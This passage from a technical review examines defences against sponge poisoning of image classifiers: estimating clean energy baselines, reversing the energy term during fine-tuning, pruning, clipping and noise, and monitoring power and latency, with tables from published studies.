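Setting a tighter cap requires an estimate of the clean ratio, and an owner who outsources training presumably lacks the resources to train a second copy of the model. A smaller network trained on the same images might provide that estimate. Cinà and colleagues did not propose this, but their results for clean models allow a rough test.

On CIFAR10, the energy ratio of a clean VGG16 was 0.060 lower than that of a clean ResNet18. If the gap were the same on other images, an owner could predict a clean VGG16's ratio by training only a ResNet18, which needs about a tenth as many operations, and subtracting 0.060 from its ratio.

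| Images | Clean ResNet18 | Predicted VGG16 | Actual clean VGG16 | VGG16 poisoned with λ = 1, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| CelebA | 0.673 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.965 |

The predictions are within about 2% of the actual ratios. With a cap 5% above each prediction, both clean models would have passed and both poisoned ones would have failed, even though the poisoned ones come from the weaker attack. An attacker who stayed under that cap could have raised energy use by at most about 5%.

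Two predictions are not much evidence, and both come from one group that trained every network in the same way. An honest outside trainer might choose a different weight decay or step size, which could change how many activations are zero. The owner also needs clean copies of both networks on a public image set to measure the gap. Still, the appropriate energy level seems easier to estimate than Cinà and colleagues suggest.

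An owner might get a baseline with even less effort by comparing the model's early layers with those of a public model that has the same architecture. The early layers of image networks tend to detect edges and colours whatever the photographs show, so the two models might have similar firing rates there. If 90% of neurons fired where the public model had 50%, the owner would have good reason to investigate. Poisoning made roughly that difference after ResNet18's first ReLU on CIFAR10. Nobody seems to have tested how similar these rates are across clean models.

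Sponge poisoning left the constants added before ReLU further from the clean model's than SkipSponge did, which could be another clue. But some of this difference would exist even without an attack, because the sponge-poisoned model was trained from scratch, whereas the SkipSponge model started out as the clean model. Training a second clean model from other random weights would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

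### Reversing the sign of the energy term

Once an owner suspects a model, they can try to repair it. Cinà and colleagues propose to continue training it with the attacker's own energy objective, but with the opposite sign:

Σ L(x, y, w) over all samples in D + λ × Σ E(x, w) over the samples in P

Training now lowers the objective by making fewer neurons fire. In the earlier example, ordinary training moved a weight from 0.5 to 0.3 and the attack moved it to 0.6. A repair step uses a gradient of 2 + 3 = 5 and moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.

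They took the six models from their main experiments that used the most energy and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs, applying the energy term to 5% of the images. The step size started at 0.025, a quarter of its initial value in the original training. The fourth column of energy figures below, calculated from theirs, gives the fall in the ratio as a share of the rise the attack caused.

| Model and images | Clean ratio | Poisoned ratio | Repaired ratio | Attack's increase removed | Accuracy: clean, poisoned, repaired |
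|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 88% | 0.923, 0.909, 0.904 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 88% | 0.880, 0.879, 0.855 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 55% | 0.947, 0.929, 0.927 |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 18% | 0.933, 0.932, 0.903 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 136% | 0.762, 0.781, 0.780 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 120% | 0.771, 0.797, 0.787 |

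On CIFAR10, the repaired models used only about 3% more energy than clean ones, though VGG16 lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The repaired face models used less energy than clean ones and were more accurate, with ResNet18 using 16% less energy and gaining 1.8 points of accuracy. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the repair, because nobody had trained the clean model to save energy. Applying the same term to a clean model would presumably give a similar saving.

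The repair largely failed for VGG16 on traffic signs, which still used 29% more energy than the clean model and was 3 points less accurate. The smoothing constant σ may be part of the reason. The attack on this model used a σ of 0.0001, which rewards activations up to about 0.03, but the repair used 0.000001, which acts mainly on activations below 0.003. At an activation of 0.03, the slope of the smooth count is about 0.07 with the repair's σ and about 17 with a σ of 0.001, the value Cinà and colleagues used to repair ResNet18 on the same images. The energy term would therefore have had almost no effect on many of the neurons that the attack had switched on. In the other five cases, the repair's σ was at least as large as the attack's.

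A larger σ might not have saved the model. Cinà and colleagues picked the settings that gave low energy and high accuracy in fewer epochs, so larger values may have reduced accuracy too much here. They found that high values of σ set more activations to zero and very small ones made training unstable. Setting λ too high produced models that used less energy than clean ones but classified badly. They also warn that a severe reduction can leave neurons stuck at 0. Further training may be unable to reactivate them because they get no gradient.

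### Is the damage irreversible?

In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, fine-tuning a poisoned model undid most or all of the damage in four of six cases. This contradicts a literal reading of their conclusion that the attack "is irreversible unless the victim completely retrains the attacked model", because fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights.

Their main argument is that repair takes too much computation. It took 100 epochs, as many as the original training, and shorter fine-tuning left models that used more energy or were less accurate than clean ones. An owner might as well discard the model and train a new one, which would avoid the risk of a bad repair like that of VGG16 on traffic signs. The abstract of the 2025 journal version drops the word "irreversible" and says that repair by fine-tuning has "prohibitive costs for most users".

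The repair could probably take less time. The step size shrank by 5% after each epoch, so the first 20 epochs account for 65% of the summed step sizes and the first 50 for 93%. The small, late steps help accuracy settle but can't move the weights far. A schedule designed for a short repair might get most of the benefit in a fraction of the time.

The argument also applies to fewer people than "most users" suggests. It covers owners who outsourced training because they lacked suitable hardware and can't afford a second run. An owner who paid one trainer can usually pay another, which doubles the cost of the model, unless the first run used up the budget. A company that outsourced for convenience could do the repair itself. In federated learning, the clients supply the computing power and training often continues anyway, so the server could ask honest clients to add the reversed term in later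 rounds. The models in these experiments are small enough to train on a single desktop graphics card. The argument is strongest for very large models, but Cinà and colleagues tested neither the attack nor the repair on them.

Whether a poisoned model is worth repairing also depends on how much its owner uses it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that a defence is worthwhile only if it uses less energy than the attack would waste. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so 100 epochs on CIFAR10's 50,000 images take as much computation as about 15 million classifications. If poisoning adds 23% to the energy of each classification, the model wastes as much energy as the training uses after classifying about 65 million images. If the training hardware uses ten times as much energy per operation as the accelerator that runs the model, that number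 rises to about 650 million.

A camera that classifies one image per second would take between 2 and 20 years to waste that much energy, and its owner might reasonably do nothing. An app with a million users who each classify ten images a day would waste the same amount in 7 to 65 days. These estimates count only energy, and for a medical device that has to last until the evening, a shorter battery life could justify the repair much sooner.

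### Pruning a model for wearable sensors

A less demanding option is to prune the delivered model by removing the parts that contribute least. Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and neuron pruning removes whole neurons. Many owners already prune models for small devices, and pruning needs no help from the trainer.

*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* tests pruning on small networks that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, using the public datasets UCI HAR and MotionSense. The researchers applied the same energy objective as Cinà and colleagues to 10% or 100% of the training samples, with λ at 1 and σ at 0.00001. They then pruned between 10% and 50% of the weights or neurons and measured accuracy, energy and prediction time.

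They report that pruning 10% of the neurons cut energy and delay significantly at similar accuracy. Pruning more saved more energy and time but lowered accuracy, especially when they removed neurons. They show these results in charts, without giving figures in the text for the energy before and after pruning or the accuracy lost. Gu and colleagues say the study reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

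A fourfold overhead is hard to believe. On a zero-skipping chip, it would require a clean energy ratio of 0.25 or less, far below that of any clean image network above. These researchers ran the models on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, not a zero-skipping chip, and estimated energy with the software package CodeCarbon. Some readings were zero because the networks used too little energy for CodeCarbon to register. Near that limit, a tiny random difference can produce a large ratio.

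Weight pruning reduced delay more than neuron pruning did, which is another reason to suspect noise in the pruning results. The opposite would be expected, because removing neurons can make the network smaller, while an ordinary graphics card still multiplies by weights that have been set to zero.

Even on suitable hardware, pruning might save energy without undoing the attack. In the earlier example, the model has 1,000 multiplications, of which a clean version skips 400 and a poisoned one skips 100. If the owner sets half of the weights to zero, spread evenly, and the chip skips zero weights too, the clean model performs 300 multiplications and the poisoned one performs 450, still 50% more.

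| Model | Before pruning | After pruning half of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 300 |
| Poisoned | 900 | 450 |
| Energy increase | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pruned poisoned model uses less energy than the original clean one. But the study found that pruning also reduced the energy use of clean models, so the attack still raises energy use by 50% for an owner who would have pruned the model anyway. Pruning counteracts the attack only if it removes a larger share of the poisoned model's work than of the clean one's.

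The researchers did not test an attacker who expects the owner to prune. Gu and colleagues consider this a general weakness of the field, because none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Defences tested on both sponge poisoning and SkipSponge

Te Lintelo and colleagues ran a broader test of cheap repairs on models attacked by SkipSponge and by sponge poisoning. They tried:

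- adding random noise to the weights or constants,
- clipping, which cuts off the most extreme values,
- fine-pruning, which sets constants to zero and then briefly retrains the model,
- fine-tuning with a stronger penalty on large weights.

They increased the noise, clipping or pruning until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They retrained for only 5% of the original number of epochs, to keep the repair realistic for an owner who outsources training. They first applied noise and clipping to the weights of convolutional layers, as is usual, and then used an adapted form that only lowers the constants feeding into ReLU. They tested fine-pruning only in the adapted form.

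The table gives the energy increase that remained on CIFAR10, in per cent.

| Defence | VGG16, SkipSponge | VGG16, sponge poisoning | ResNet18, SkipSponge | ResNet18, sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 32.6 | 3.0 | 22.6 |
| Noise on weights | 4.1 | 32.4 | 2.9 | 22.5 |
| Noise on constants | 0.4 | 32.3 | 0.8 | 22.6 |
| Clipped weights | 4.2 | 32.9 | 3.1 | 22.6 |
| Clipped constants | 1.5 | 32.3 | −0.1 | 22.7 |
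| Fine-pruned constants | 1.9 | 31.6 | 0.8 | 22.7 |

The adapted defences removed much of SkipSponge's effect, which is expected because SkipSponge changes only constants. Fine-pruning also restored ResNet18's accuracy from 87% to 91%, close to the clean model's 92%. It had little effect on some other models, and it visibly blurred the pictures from an image-editing network.

Almost no defense worked against sponge poisoning on the image classifiers. Fine-pruning a VGG16 trained on traffic signs reduced its accuracy from 74% to 51% and still left the energy increase at 25.8%. The one clear success was clipping the constants of a VGG16 trained on handwritten digits, which cut the energy increase from 8.9% to 0.1%.

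Te Lintelo and colleagues explain the failures by noting that sponge poisoning alters all of a model's parameters, so changing the constants alone can't reverse it. Their stopping rule may also have contributed, because if lowering the constants damaged accuracy early on, they would have stopped before many neurons became inactive.

The stronger penalty on large weights reduced energy use in some cases, sometimes to below the clean level, but accuracy fell each time. On CIFAR10 models with sponge poisoning, the heaviest penalty raised energy use further and made the models unusable. The penalty shrinks every weight, including those unrelated to the attack. Reversing the energy term acts directly on the neurons that fire, which may be why it succeeded where these methods did not, although it also ran for 20 times as many epochs. Nobody seems to have compared the methods over the same number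 of epochs.

Without any retraining, the owner could also modify ReLU to output 0 for anything below a small threshold, such as 0.03, and then check how much accuracy and energy change. Many of the added activations may be weak, and if they contribute little to the model's answers, this could restore many of the zeros with little loss of accuracy. There seem to be no tests of this method on sponge-poisoned models. Gu and colleagues mention an input-based attack that withstood activation thresholding, so the method may not work.

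### Watching power and latency in use

After deployment, the owner can keep measuring power, running time and activation sparsity (the share of activations that are zero). Gu and colleagues describe monitoring sparsity as a lightweight way to detect sponge examples. The method suits sponge examples well because each one stands out against the ordinary inputs around it.

A poisoned model uses too much energy from the day it is deployed, so a monitor that learns its baseline from that model will not flag the excess. The baseline has to come from another source, such as the acceptance test or the previous version of the model. Comparing a device's energy use with its own history is better suited to attacks that begin after deployment, such as flipped bits in memory or a harmful update to a federated model.

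The owner can release the new model gradually, installing it on some devices and leaving the old one on others, and compare battery drain in the two groups over the same days. Weather, phone settings and usage then affect both groups alike. If battery drain has a standard deviation of 30% across devices, the standard error of the difference with 1,000 devices in each group is 30% × √(2/1,000), or about 1.3%. An increase of 5% would therefore be detectable, though not on any single phone. However, the increase may have a legitimate cause, such as a larger architecture.

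Monitoring uses energy too, so it makes sense to count zeros on only a small sample of inputs, say one in a thousand. A zero-skipping accelerator already has to identify the zeros, so a counter should add very little overhead.

Latency is a less sensitive alarm than power, since some chips save no time on zeros and the model may be only one stage of a longer process. Gu and colleagues give a condition for when a slowdown causes a missed deadline. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time T, and the deadline is D, the stage has to become slower by a factor A of more than

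1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose the whole process takes 20 milliseconds, the model accounts for 40% of that time, and the deadline is 25 milliseconds. The process would miss the deadline only if the model took more than 1 + 0.25/0.4 = 1.625 times as long. An alarm triggered only by missed deadlines would therefore not detect a poisoned model that took 1.4 times as long.

When an alarm sounds, the owner first has to rule out heat, a busy device or a change in the inputs. Rerunning the saved images from the acceptance test and counting the zeros in each layer's output does this well, because temperature and background programs don't affect the count. If the count has changed, the model or the software that runs it has changed since delivery. The owner can check the model file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and reinstall the original if the hash doesn't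 match the stored one. If the count is the same as at delivery but well below a clean baseline, the model was probably inefficient when it arrived.

Restoring an earlier version of the model stops the extra energy use and latency immediately, provided the owner kept one and it is clean. Otherwise, a smaller model can take over while the owner repairs or replaces the poisoned one. Gu and colleagues warn that a fallback can become a target, because an attacker who can set off the alarm can force the owner onto the weaker system.

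An owner with no replacement model can still plan for the worst case, because sponge poisoning can only remove the energy savings from zeros. If the clean model's energy ratio is 0.749, the poisoned model can use at most about 34% more energy than the clean one. A device with a battery and cooling system designed for that maximum would keep working as specified even if the attack removed every zero.
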